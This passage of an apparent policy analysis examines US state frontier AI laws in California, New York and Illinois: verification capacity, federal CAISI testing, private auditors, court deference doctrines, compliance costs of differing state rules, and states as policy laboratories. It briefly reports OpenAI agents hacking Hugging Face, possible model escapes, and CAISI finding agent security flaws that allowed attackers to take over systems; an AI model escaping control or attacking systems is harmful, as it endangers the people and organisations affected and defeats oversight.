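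Singer and colleagues called SB 53 a "critical first step" that produces evidence for later policy. They also concluded that California needs a stronger "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the people and organisations that can test a developer's claims. They wanted the state to get enough information about serious incidents and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Their conclusions suggest that the state has made more progress on disclosure than on verification.

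The careers of the report's contributors show how hard it is to recruit for this work. Of its writers, Michael Chen has since joined Cal OES, but Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar went to Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the report, went to OpenAI. Developers pay far more than a state can. Still, one good hire matters a great deal to an office with two positions for this work.

Gilman and Phillips, the leaders New York has announced, both come from law and compliance. They know how to run an investigation, but they will need engineers to tell them whether a test measured what the developer said it did. California got some expertise from the panel that advised on Newsom's November recommendations. According to the Governor of California, one member, Rob Reich, had been a senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute, the federal testing body now called CAISI. Such advisers can help design a law,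 but the state can't rely on them to be on call for incidents such as a model escape.

### Access to models and secrets

None of the three laws gives state officials a right to test a model. The officials see what a developer publishes, its confidential summaries and any incident reports. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and must rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

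The attorneys general of California and New York can subpoena documents, which could include raw test results or internal messages. That makes state supervision stronger than ARI's description suggests, but an attorney general needs some reason to start looking. In September 2026, James's office in New York tried to get more tips by publicising a portal where technology workers can report dangerous or possibly illegal AI development.

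Classified information is a bigger obstacle. Federal agencies know things about weapons design that they can't put in a public safety test, and they decide who may see them. Since 2010 the Department of Homeland Security has been able to give state officials security clearances, usually up to the Secret level. Cal OES oversees California's network of centers for sharing threat intelligence, so some of its staff probably have clearances already. But a clearance doesn't entitle anyone to a particular document. If a federal agency found that a model could help design a nuclear weapon, it could decline to tell California. A developer that learned of a classified result would also break federal law by passing the details to state employees who lack clearances.

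### The federal testing center

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has better access but much weaker legal powers. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in 2024, three to four times what California's governor later requested for SB 53, and early accounts put its staff at a few dozen at most.

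In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. That access has produced results that a state could not have got from documents. In 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two new security flaws. According to OpenAI, an attacker who combined them with another technique could, about half the time, take over the systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI can also work with the Defense and Energy Departments, whose staff include weapons experts with security clearances.

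But developers can withdraw from these agreements. CAISI can't write binding rules, fine anyone, stop a release or compel a company to hand over a model. Congress never gave CAISI those powers, so *Loper Bright* did not take them away.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called California one of the two jurisdictions best able to pass binding rules that affect frontier developers, because so many of them are based there. California could sue a developer for breaking a safety promise, but it might never learn about a dangerous flaw that CAISI had found but had no power to make the developer fix. Closer cooperation between CAISI and California would help both, but it is hard to arrange while the White House is trying to get rid of state AI laws.

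### Private auditors

Private auditors could do some of the checking that states lack the staff to do. Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. California took a more cautious approach in two laws that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third-party AI auditors* (2026) reported.

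Developers don't have to use the independent organisations that California will certify under SB 813. The state must publish its criteria for approving these organisations by 1 May 2027 (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit by one of them is relevant to the developer's liability but does not settle it. That gives developers some reason to pay for an audit.

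AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems under California's rules to join a state registry starting in 2029. The first audits in Illinois are due before that registry opens.

The legislature considered a more elaborate system. According to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 813, a state commission would have written minimum standards for compliance with California law and advanced standards for safety practices that went substantially further. The commission would also have set procedures for suspending or removing auditors. Auditors have a stronger reason to be honest when they fear losing their registration, so the value of the final system will depend partly on how readily California removes bad auditors.

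Private auditors have a conflict of interest because the companies they examine usually choose and pay them. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts while earning large fees from Enron for auditing and consulting. Illinois's ban on financial ties and result-based fees doesn't remove this conflict, because a strict auditor could still lose the contract the following year.

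*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) shows how much auditors' honesty can depend on how they are chosen, paid and checked. It studied industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the ordinary system, auditors often reported that plants met the legal limit when they did not. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to wrongly report that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

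A state could copy much of this. New York already collects fees from developers, so it could use the money to assign and pay auditors itself. A proposal known as RAISE Act 2.0 would be a partial step, requiring independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The comparison with Gujarat is limited, though, because inspectors can measure smoke from a chimney twice and compare the numbers, while two competent testers can reasonably disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

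Frontier AI also has few qualified auditors, and many of them have worked for a developer or might want to. Auditors may depend on developers for access to the models they use in other research. Rules about shareholdings and fees don't address either problem. A state could reduce both problems by making auditors wait before taking a job with a company they have examined, and by guaranteeing them access to models.

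### Sharing reports among states

States could also share what they learn. The same few developers will send similar reports to California, New York and Illinois, while the other 47 states will get none, though their residents use the same models. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York send confidential safety reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. DIGIT is well placed to do this because it is part of a financial regulator.

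Narayan was particularly concerned about models that developers use internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products. Most of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were copies of an unreleased research model. A state that receives no confidential summaries would normally learn little about such a model.

Financial regulation suggests that states could supervise frontier developers through a joint team of AI specialists, which might be more realistic than a separate team in each state. State bank regulators share a national licensing system for mortgage lenders and other financial companies, and in 2020 they introduced a common examination system so that several states can examine one company together. In *United States Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld an agreement, made without Congress's approval, under which states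 jointly audited companies that did business in many of them.

Cal OES also refers visitors to the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which passes warnings about cyberattacks among state and local governments. The center would suit an urgent alert about an AI agent attacking computer systems. A financial regulators' platform is probably better for long, confidential risk assessments, which fewer people need to see.

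Sharing the reports also has risks. The three laws exempt them from public records requests, but a state that received a copy might have to release it under its own law unless it agreed to protections first. A single store of reports about developers' weaknesses would also attract hackers. If New York's reports are vague, sending them to more states won't make them more informative. But officials in other states could notice inconsistencies or connect an incident report with something that happened locally.

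### Limits that apply only to federal agencies

The three Supreme Court doctrines that have weakened federal agencies, *Loper Bright*, *Jarkesy* and the major questions doctrine, don't apply to state agencies. The major questions doctrine doesn't reach them because it concerns powers delegated by Congress. If the Commerce Department and DIGIT adopted the same reporting rule under equally vague statutes, only Commerce would have to defend its rule under *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine.

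Early evidence suggests this is a real advantage. Craig (2025), in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, collected court decisions that cited the case in the six months after it was decided. Lower federal courts struck down new agency rules almost 84 percent of the time, but upheld other agency actions more than 60 percent of the time. Craig warned that many of the rules would have been vulnerable even without Loper Bright. Opponents are also more likely to challenge weak rules, so the 84 percent figure does not mean most federal rules would fail.

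States can also limit judicial deference to their own agencies. In 2025, Kentucky, Oklahoma and Texas told their courts to interpret the law without deferring to state agencies. Ballotpedia counted 34 bills on the subject in 21 states that year. None of those three states has a frontier AI law, but a Texas agency that administered one would have roughly the same difficulty defending its interpretation in court as a federal agency has after *Loper Bright*.

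Courts in other states vary in how much they defer to agencies. *State Attorneys General Will Dominate Post-Chevron Litigation* (Taylor, Nolette and Frey, 2026) reports that courts in South Carolina and Georgia generally defer, while Delaware's supreme court does not. Pennsylvania's courts give considerable weight to formal rules and less to informal guidance. The article argues that *Loper Bright* will have its most important effects in the states, where attorneys general will both challenge federal agencies and defend their own states' agencies.

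The 28 state decisions that Craig examined, from 17 states and the District of Columbia, don't show a rush to follow the Supreme Court. When a case concerned state administrative law, courts nearly always found that *Loper Bright* did not change the outcome. Hawaii's supreme court openly rejected the reasoning in *Loper Bright*, writing that it did not believe judges had more expertise than the agencies that run complex programmes every day. A Michigan court said the decision had "no particular relevance" to a dispute under state law.

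Courts in Vermont and North Dakota avoided the issue of deference to agencies by deciding cases on other grounds. Courts in states that already refused to defer, such as Colorado and Wisconsin, cited *Loper Bright* with approval. North Carolina's supreme court ended deference in a dispute over Philip Morris's tax credits, and a dissenting justice worried that the court might be following the federal trend. Indiana's legislature had abolished deference shortly before, and a justice on the state's supreme court quoted Kagan's dissent to argue that the court had gone too far in carrying out the change.

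These findings cover only six months of decisions that mention *Loper Bright*, so they leave out any decision in which a court kept deferring to a state agency without mentioning the case. The sample included no New York decisions, and the three California decisions all concerned federal law.

### Courts in California, New York and Illinois

California courts decide for themselves what a statute means and weigh an agency's view much as federal courts do under *Skidmore*. The state's supreme court set out this approach in *Yamaha v. State Board of Equalization* (1998). Courts defer more when the legislature has given an agency power to make rules, and then ask mainly whether the rule is within that power and reasonably necessary to carry out the statute.

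The end of *Chevron* therefore changes little in California. State agencies also have few rules to defend under SB 53, because the legislature wrote the main duties into the act. If the legislature adopts the November recommendations and tells an agency to set safety standards, the wording of that grant of authority will matter much more.

Under California's own jury rule, companies have no right to a jury when the state seeks civil penalties under its main consumer protection laws, as the state supreme court held in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020). A court must still impose those penalties, as it must under SB 53.

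Illinois courts give substantial weight to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, though that reading does not bind them. This could help the emergency management agency if a developer disputes what SB 315 requires.

New York courts defer to an agency when the meaning of a statute depends on specialised knowledge, but not when the question is simply what the words mean. DIGIT might get deference on whether a certain kind of test reveals a dangerous capability, but would be less likely to get it on whether an injury counts as "bodily injury".

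New York courts also have an older counterpart to the major questions doctrine. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health agency's ban on smoking in many public places because the agency had weighed health against economic interests with little guidance from the legislature, which had repeatedly failed to agree on such a ban. The court used similar reasoning in 2014 to strike down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks. But in 2022 it upheld a Department of Financial Services rule that agents selling life insurance and annuities must act in their customers' best interests.

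*Boreali* could matter if DIGIT used its rulemaking power to require reports of escapes that injure nobody. The express grant of that power and the technical subject would help DIGIT, but a developer could point out that lawmakers dropped a broader definition of an incident. A rule limiting developers' computing power would be much harder to defend under the current act. RAISE Act 2.0 could include such limits, which would largely avoid the *Boreali* problem because the legislature would have made the decision.

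## What differing state rules cost

A company that offers a frontier model across the country has to comply with the laws of every state that regulates such models. Trade groups and the White House call these laws a patchwork that costs too much. "Patchwork" can refer to several problems. A company may have to file the same information in several states, face duties that contradict each other, or pay lawyers to work out what a new law means. The strictest state may also set the rule for the whole country, which leaves voters elsewhere without a say. Frontier laws cause some of these problems, while others come mostly from laws on hiring, chatbots and consumer data.

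### Bills and laws

Critics often measure the patchwork of state rules by counting bills. State legislatures were considering more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, according to *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026), a June review by the law firm Goodwin. Crenshaw and Richards (2025) at the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, counted over 1,100 introduced in 2025. A Stanford report that Goodwin cites found that 150 became law that year. That is roughly one in seven, though the two counts may define an AI bill differently.

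Very few of these bills concern frontier models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, reports that three states have enacted frontier laws and that Michigan and Massachusetts were considering similar bills in mid-2026. *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*, a survey of state AI bills by the International Center for Law & Economics, found that most do not regulate how companies build AI systems. Far more bills concern chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* lists nearly 100 in 2026.

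The total of 1,500 bills is a poor measure of what state rules cost frontier developers. Most of the bills would not have applied to model training, and developers have no reports to file under a bill that fails. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a free-market legal group, argues that even a proposed bill creates uncertainty that can discourage investment. That is plausible for a serious bill in California, which a developer's lawyers would follow closely.

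### Duplicate paperwork

The frontier laws create duplicate paperwork. A large frontier developer will have to send incident reports and summaries of internal risks to officials in each state, and register separately in New York and Illinois. But it can write most of the content once. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws' definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical. A developer that writes its safety framework in the detail New York requires can probably publish the same document for all three states.

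Nobody has published a measured cost of complying with the frontier laws. The oldest, SB 53, has been in force for less than a year. The nearest official figure is for a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that the department expected up to 15 companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year complying, or about 333 hours each. At $100.61 an hour, the rate for lawyers in a California cost study, each company would spend about $33,500 a year.

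The Chamber and two technology trade groups told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, tried to check the figure by asking three chatbots to act as compliance officers. They estimated 280, 380 and 1,140 hours for a company's first year. Rinehart concluded from this and similar tests that official estimates are systematically too low, but one chatbot's estimate for this rule was lower than the department's and another was close to it. The chatbot estimates are also guesses rather than measurements. Rinehart's better evidence is a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which found large errors in both directions in agencies' paperwork estimates.

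The highest dollar figure Rinehart reports came from the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, who thought the federal rule could cost a company up to $815,500 a year. That is only 0.16 percent of $500 million, the revenue at which a state's heavier duties begin. State laws could cost more because they require things the federal rule did not, such as a published framework.

### Conflicting duties

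Two laws conflict when a company can't obey one without breaking the other. The three frontier laws don't seem to conflict in this way. Their deadlines for reporting an incident differ, but a developer that meets the shortest one will normally meet the others too.

Conflicts are more likely when states regulate what an AI product does. California's AB 1018, for example, would require performance reviews, outside audits and a right to opt out of automated decisions. The International Center for Law & Economics' *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork* warns that the bill could conflict with other states' laws.

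A company can sometimes avoid a conflict by selling different products in different states. Illinois, for example, has strict rules on biometric data such as face scans. ITIF's *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* reports that Nest, which makes smart home devices, did not offer facial recognition to customers there. A chatbot company could similarly switch off a feature in one state. But training a separate frontier model for one state would be impractical, so if two states required incompatible safeguards in the model itself, the conflict would be much harder to avoid.

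### Legal uncertainty

Developers have no body of court decisions interpreting the frontier laws. The Hugging Face hack showed how much can depend on the definition of a critical safety incident. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but AI auditing has few settled ones. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*, which supports the law, suggests that the state's emergency management agency publish guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. The agency has until 2028, when the audit duty begins.

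The cost of misreading a state law depends heavily on who can sue. Illinois's biometric privacy law lets individuals sue companies, and the state's supreme court ruled in 2019 that they need not show actual harm. ITIF counted about 300 lawsuits under the law that year and twice as many in 2020. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such suit. State frontier AI laws leave the main penalties to attorneys general, so a developer that misreads one risks far less than a company that misreads the biometric law.

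A developer preparing for New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, also does not know how long the law will last, because the White House keeps looking for ways to override it.

### When one state sets the rule for all

Because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country, one state's law can change how that model behaves everywhere. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier companies to comply with the strictest common standard. The law firm Crowell & Moring went further in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), writing that the three states had created what is essentially a national framework. The spread of one state's rules nationwide is usually called the California effect. California has about 12 percent of the country's people and 14 percent of its economic output, according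 to the International Center for Law & Economics, so few companies can afford to leave.

This effect reduces duplicate work because a company that follows one strict rule everywhere does not need separate procedures for each state. OpenAI has endorsed the result, and MultiState reports that the company sees the matching state laws as the basis of a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism".

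When developers follow the strictest state's rule nationwide, they do more harm if that rule is a bad one. That risk is small while the frontier laws mostly require disclosure, but California's November 2026 proposals would affect people in other states much more. A developer that redesigned a model to meet California's safety standards would probably offer the redesigned model in every state.

Critics also argue that small companies suffer most. *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China*, a 2026 opinion article in Fortune, argues that big technology companies can absorb the cost of differing rules, while for startups it is an "insurmountable barrier to entry". *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), objects that some state proposals would impose significant costs on out-of-state developers, often with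 unclear benefits for the state's own residents.

This is a reasonable worry about laws on hiring or chatbots, which can apply to any business that uses AI, but it is a weak objection to the frontier laws. Those laws do not cover startups that build on another company's model, and their heavier duties apply only to companies above the revenue threshold.

### Voters without a say

About a fifth of Americans live in California, New York and Illinois. Everyone else uses the same models but can't vote for the legislators who regulate them. In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, policy analyst Adam Thierer cites "No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy", an earlier column he wrote with Kevin Frazier. Frazier's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) also argues that no state has the authority to project its laws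 into another, which is partly a constitutional claim.

Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, make a similar point about Europe. Meta and Google changed their products worldwide to satisfy European rules because breaking those rules was expensive. Mei and Broyde call this "compliance without consent" and argue that a rule does not become legitimate just because companies follow it. The same reasoning applies to a Texan who uses a chatbot that follows California's rules.

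If the three states' laws became identical, developers would have less paperwork, but Texans would still have had no part in writing the rules. Texans do elect members of Congress, and Congress can replace the state laws if it agrees on an alternative. A lack of rules would also affect people without their consent, since a dangerous model released in California could hurt someone in Texas. The objection that outsiders had no say is weaker against a state hiring law, because most of the people the law protects live or work in that state.

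### What the large estimates measure

The largest cost figures in this debate come from studies of other kinds of law. People often cite a 2022 estimate by ITIF, a technology policy think tank whose funders include large technology companies. ITIF estimated that if all 50 states passed privacy laws, the laws would cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year, and more than $1 trillion over ten years. Small businesses would pay $20 billion to $23 billion of the yearly cost.

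ITIF counted the privacy restrictions each state passed between 2003 and 2021. It gave more weight to restrictions from states with large consumer and advertising industries, and to industries that spend more on software per worker. It then compared these scores with businesses' earnings and found that each additional restriction was associated with a 0.39 percent fall in earnings. California's main privacy law counted as ten restrictions, so ITIF estimated its cost at 3.9 percent of the state's $1.19 trillion in business earnings, or about $46 billion a year. For the 50-state figure, ITIF assumed that states would adopt privacy laws as quickly as they had adopted data breach laws, with 32 states acting in the first five years.

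ITIF calls this a rough projection, limited by the available data. A bigger problem for the patchwork debate is that the model counts restrictions without measuring how much they differ. It would still assign a large out-of-state cost to fifty identical laws, even though a company could comply with all of them in the same way. ITIF's press release, *50-State Patchwork of Privacy Laws Could Cost $1 Trillion More* (2022), nevertheless presented the figure as the extra cost compared with a single federal law.

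ITIF supported its model by noting that its $46 billion estimate for the same California law was close to that of a 2019 study for the state's attorney general, which put the cost at up to $55 billion. But the 2019 study estimated the cost of initial compliance, while ITIF estimated a cost that recurs every year, so the similarity is weaker evidence for the model than it seems.

States have also moved more slowly than ITIF assumed. Twenty had comprehensive privacy laws by January 2026, according to Crenshaw (2026), and most followed Virginia's version, while California and Maryland were stricter. A common template should make compliance cheaper than ITIF estimated. But ITIF put Virginia among the strictest states, so the states that copied its law may have adopted more restrictions than ITIF expected.

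The US Chamber's estimate is even less useful for judging what differing state rules cost, because it estimates the cost of applying one strict rule across the whole country. Crenshaw and Richards started with a think tank's forecast that Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination would reduce productivity in the state by 1 percent. They used a commercial economic model to apply the same reduction nationwide, and estimated a loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in output by 2030. The result also depends heavily on the assumed 1 percent, and Colorado has since replaced the law.

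ACT | The App Association (2025), a trade group for app developers, cites an EU-funded study that put compliance at 17.22 percent of the cost of building a regulated AI system. That study covered a single European law, so it too offers little evidence about the cost of having several.

None of these figures can be scaled down to frontier developers. California's own economists expected its recent rules on cybersecurity, risk assessments and automated decisions to cost about $3.4 billion in the first year, according to figures in Rinehart. The underlying privacy law covers more than 52,000 businesses, while there are perhaps 15 frontier developers.

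### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows what the cost to one company depends on:

Total cost = F(1 + (n − 1)d)

F is the cost of complying with the first state's law, n is the number of states with such laws, and d is the share of the work that is new for each additional law. A d of 0 means a company can reuse everything it did for the first state, and a d of 1 means it has to start again each time.

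Suppose complying with the first law costs $2 million, a figure invented for illustration. Each further law would cost another $200,000 if it added 10 percent of new work, or another $1.6 million if it added 80 percent.

| States with a frontier law | Total if d = 0.1 | Total if d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $2.4 million | $5.2 million |
| 20 | $5.8 million | $32.4 million |

For a company with revenue of exactly $500 million, the two totals for 20 states would be about 1.2 percent and 6.5 percent of revenue. The lower total would be a minor expense, but the higher one could equal a large part of any profit the company makes. The biggest frontier developers have many times that revenue, so both totals would be a much smaller share of theirs.

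Cost depends more on how similar the laws are than on how many states pass them. Twenty similar laws would cost $5.8 million, only slightly more than three very different ones. Whether a fourth state's frontier law will be expensive therefore depends largely on how much of it is new.

In the formula, every later law adds the same share of work, which is not quite realistic. A state that copied California's law word for word might add almost none. Illinois's yearly audit could cost more than all of a developer's other paperwork, which would make d for Illinois greater than 1.

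### The case for one national rule

The White House wants Congress to replace state AI laws with a light national framework. Its legislative recommendations of March 2026 included "preempting cumbersome state AI laws" among seven main aims, according to CSIS. Crenshaw and Richards report that Trump had called for "a single federal standard, not 50 different states" when he launched the AI Action Plan in July 2025.

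The Computer & Communications Industry Association also wants a consistent national approach, with narrower rules aimed at harmful conduct. It published its annual review of state AI laws on 1 December 2026. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, summarises its complaint that differing definitions, duties and enforcement standards across states raise compliance costs and make the law harder to predict.

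In a more theoretical paper, *The Federalist's Dilemma*, Razis and Cooper (2025) accept that experiments by individual states are usually good, because states can compete to find rules that suit them. But they think a patchwork is a poor way to govern a technology that crosses state and national borders. They also worry that pressure to stop the states could push Congress into passing a hasty law.

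Razis and Cooper propose two solutions. Congress could pass a moratorium on state AI laws, which would give companies uniformity without requiring a federal standard. Or courts could enforce contract clauses in which a company and its customers choose one state's law. Companies would then compete for customers partly by choosing good rules, and states would compete to write those rules.

The second idea could work for disputes between a chatbot company and its users, but not for frontier laws, which mainly aim to protect people who have no contract with the developer. Someone killed by a biological weapon that a model helped design never had a chance to choose which state's safety rules applied. A moratorium would save developers money, but it would remove the only binding rules written specifically for frontier models.

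### How far the state laws have converged

The best reply to these arguments is that the frontier laws turned out to be very similar. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary from February, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) found that New York had directly copied much of SB 53, including most of its legislative findings. They found the remaining differences small, though some mattered. As a result, they wrote, developers were "not yet" facing the substantial extra burden that supporters of preemption had predicted.

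Singer had a stake in SB 53, as a lead writer of the expert report that influenced it. That report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), called harmonisation between states "critical to reducing compliance burdens on developers". But anyone can check the finding by comparing the two laws, and lawyers with no stake in SB 53 describe them in much the same way. AEI is often sceptical of regulation, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) accepts the approach the states share, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

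California and New York ended up with similar laws partly because lawmakers bargained away provisions that developers disliked. CSIS found that lawmakers in both states had considered requiring outside checks on frontier developers. New York removed its requirement after fierce opposition, and California added one in July 2025 and then removed it. The two states' laws could diverge if the politics change.

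Illinois was the first state to depart from the pattern. Davis Wright Tremaine found that the Illinois law closely mirrors SB 53, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) called its audit requirement a significant step further and said the law added to an emerging patchwork. Both descriptions are fair, because the audit is a new expense but does not conflict with anything in the California or New York laws. A developer can use the same document as its framework in all three states, so an audit for Illinois will also produce evidence about whether the developer is keeping its promises in the other two.

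California's SB 813 and AB 1405, the two auditing laws that Newsom signed in September 2026, are a bigger challenge to the convergence argument. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that they would create a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements.

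The alliance's objection is mostly about the future, since California does not currently require frontier developers to hire an auditor. If California made audits compulsory, as the November recommendations suggest, a developer's Illinois auditor might not be on California's new registry, or California might require different tests.

The November recommendations would also revive the "kill switch" for dangerous models. In an analysis that ran through June 2026, CSIS concluded that the idea had lost support, because none of the newer state bills it examined included one. If California adopts the recommendations and New York passes its proposed RAISE Act 2.0, a large frontier developer could also need a registered auditor in California, a licensed one in New York and an independent one in Illinois, all examining much the same safety framework. Unless the states accepted each other's audits,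 that would be the first large duplicate cost under the frontier laws.

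## Do states work as laboratories for AI rules?

Supporters of state AI laws often answer complaints about a patchwork of rules by calling the states laboratories. The idea comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice v. Liebmann* (1932). In that case, the Supreme Court held that a 1925 Oklahoma law requiring the state's permission to start an ice business violated the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Brandeis wrote that a "courageous State" could "serve as a laboratory" if its citizens wished, and test new policies without endangering the rest of the country.

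Brandeis wrote in his dissent that nobody knew whether controls like Oklahoma's would help an economy in depression, and he thought trial and error was the way to find out. He objected to judges blocking such experiments, and he wanted both the nation and the states to be free to try them. His dissent is therefore a weak argument against letting Congress override state laws.

Other states can learn a lot from a state law if it meets four conditions. It has to differ from the rules elsewhere. Its effects have to stay mostly inside the state, so that other states can serve as a comparison. Someone has to measure the results, and lawmakers elsewhere have to pay attention to them. Oklahoma's ice law could have come fairly close to meeting them all. Ice melts, so companies sold most of it near the plant, and anyone could have compared ice prices in Oklahoma with prices in other states. By 1932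 Arkansas had copied the law, and legislators in five more states had introduced similar bills.

### Why states may experiment too little

*Risk Taking and Reelection* (Rose-Ackerman, 1980) questioned whether state politicians have enough reason to experiment. A governor who tries a new policy may lose votes if it fails. If it works, other states can copy it without taking the risk. A politician who wants to stay in office may prefer to let another state go first.

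*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2015) presents a mathematical model of this problem. In the model's simplest form, two states with the same preferences each decide whether to pay for an experiment. Both then see the results, and a state whose own experiment failed can copy the other's success. Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that an experiment costs 0.3, has a 50 percent chance of success, and gives a gain of 1 to any state that uses the successful policy.

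| Who experiments | State A's expected gain | State B's expected gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Only State A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Neither state | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both states experiment, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one succeeds, so each state's expected payoff is 0.75 minus the 0.3 cost of experimenting, or 0.45. But if State A experiments, State B can expect 0.50 by waiting. State B's choice to wait lowers the two states' combined payoff by 0.20.

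Real states want different things, and a state gains less from a policy that suits its neighbour better. In the model, states take advantage of this by choosing experiments their neighbours would not want to copy, so that the neighbours will run their own. As a result, the states learn less from each other than they could have.

Callander and Harstad found that a central government could help by later imposing one state's policy on all states. States would then compete to have their policy chosen, which would give them a reason to experiment and to choose policies other states could accept. In a 2015 Stanford Graduate School of Business article, Callander argued that state laboratories need this kind of federal guidance to work at their best.

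Other economists disagree about how varied state experiments will be. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, was more optimistic, because a state can learn more by trying something new than by repeating its neighbour's experiment. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, expected less variety, because states that don't coordinate may all try the policy that looks most promising, whereas a national government could test several. They also pointed out that a country can run local experiments without having independent states. A 2003 survey found that the British government had run well over 100 local pilot schemes in five years.

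There is some evidence that elections discourage policy experiments. Before Congress reformed welfare in 1996, states could ask the federal government for waivers to test new welfare rules, and afterwards they could set many of the rules themselves. *The Role of Electoral Incentives for Policy Innovation* (Bernecker, Boyer and Gathmann, 2019) studied the states' choices from 1978 to 2007. Popular governors who could run again experimented less than unpopular ones, apparently because they had more to lose. Term-limited governors experimented more than those seeking re-election.

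The frontier AI laws don't clearly follow this pattern. Governor Newsom could not run for a third term, yet he vetoed the ambitious SB 1047 in 2024 and signed the milder SB 53 a year later. The governors of New York and Illinois signed frontier laws with an election coming in November 2026. A law that mostly requires disclosure from a few large companies may carry little electoral risk.

### How policies spread

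Even when a state experiments, others may copy it for reasons that have little to do with the results. In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2025) traced how 602 state policies spread from the 1950s to 2020. Until the 1990s, a state was most likely to adopt a policy if nearby states had already done so. This could mean that states learned from their neighbours, but neighbours also compete and often have similar needs.

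Since 2000, the best predictor of which policies a state adopts has been which party is in power. When one party holds the governorship and both legislative chambers, the state tends to adopt what other states under that party have adopted. On the researchers' scale, this link measured 0.64 in the 2010s, compared with 0.42 for geographic closeness. The link hardly weakened when the researchers accounted for voters' policy views. Among policies whose effects economists had studied, party mattered both for those that worked and for those that didn't.

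DellaVigna and Kim also simulated the spread of an imaginary policy that California introduced in 2000. Under the adoption patterns of the 1990s, it spread through the West and to some similar states elsewhere, such as Florida. Under those of the 2010s, it spread mainly to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, while nearby Utah and Arizona became less likely to adopt it. Most of these findings are correlations, but they weaken the assumption that policies spread because they work.

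The states that have passed frontier AI laws so far, California, New York and Illinois, are far apart, but Democrats control the governorship and both legislative chambers in all three. Three states are too few to establish that these laws spread between states controlled by the same party, and Michigan, where the parties share power, has also been considering a frontier bill.

State policies often spread through national interest groups. After Republicans won full control of Iowa's government in 2016, they weakened public-sector unions with a law that drew heavily on a proposal from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes model bills. Such groups provide research and draft text that a state legislature with a small staff might struggle to produce. But they promote their bills wherever they have political influence, which may not be where an experiment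 would be most informative.

AI safety groups did something similar in California. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action were among the formal co-sponsors of SB 1047, according to Senator Scott Wiener, the San Francisco Democrat who introduced it. CSIS found that many civil society groups worked on both the state bills and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and that some shared philanthropic funders.

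### From SB 1047 to Illinois's audits

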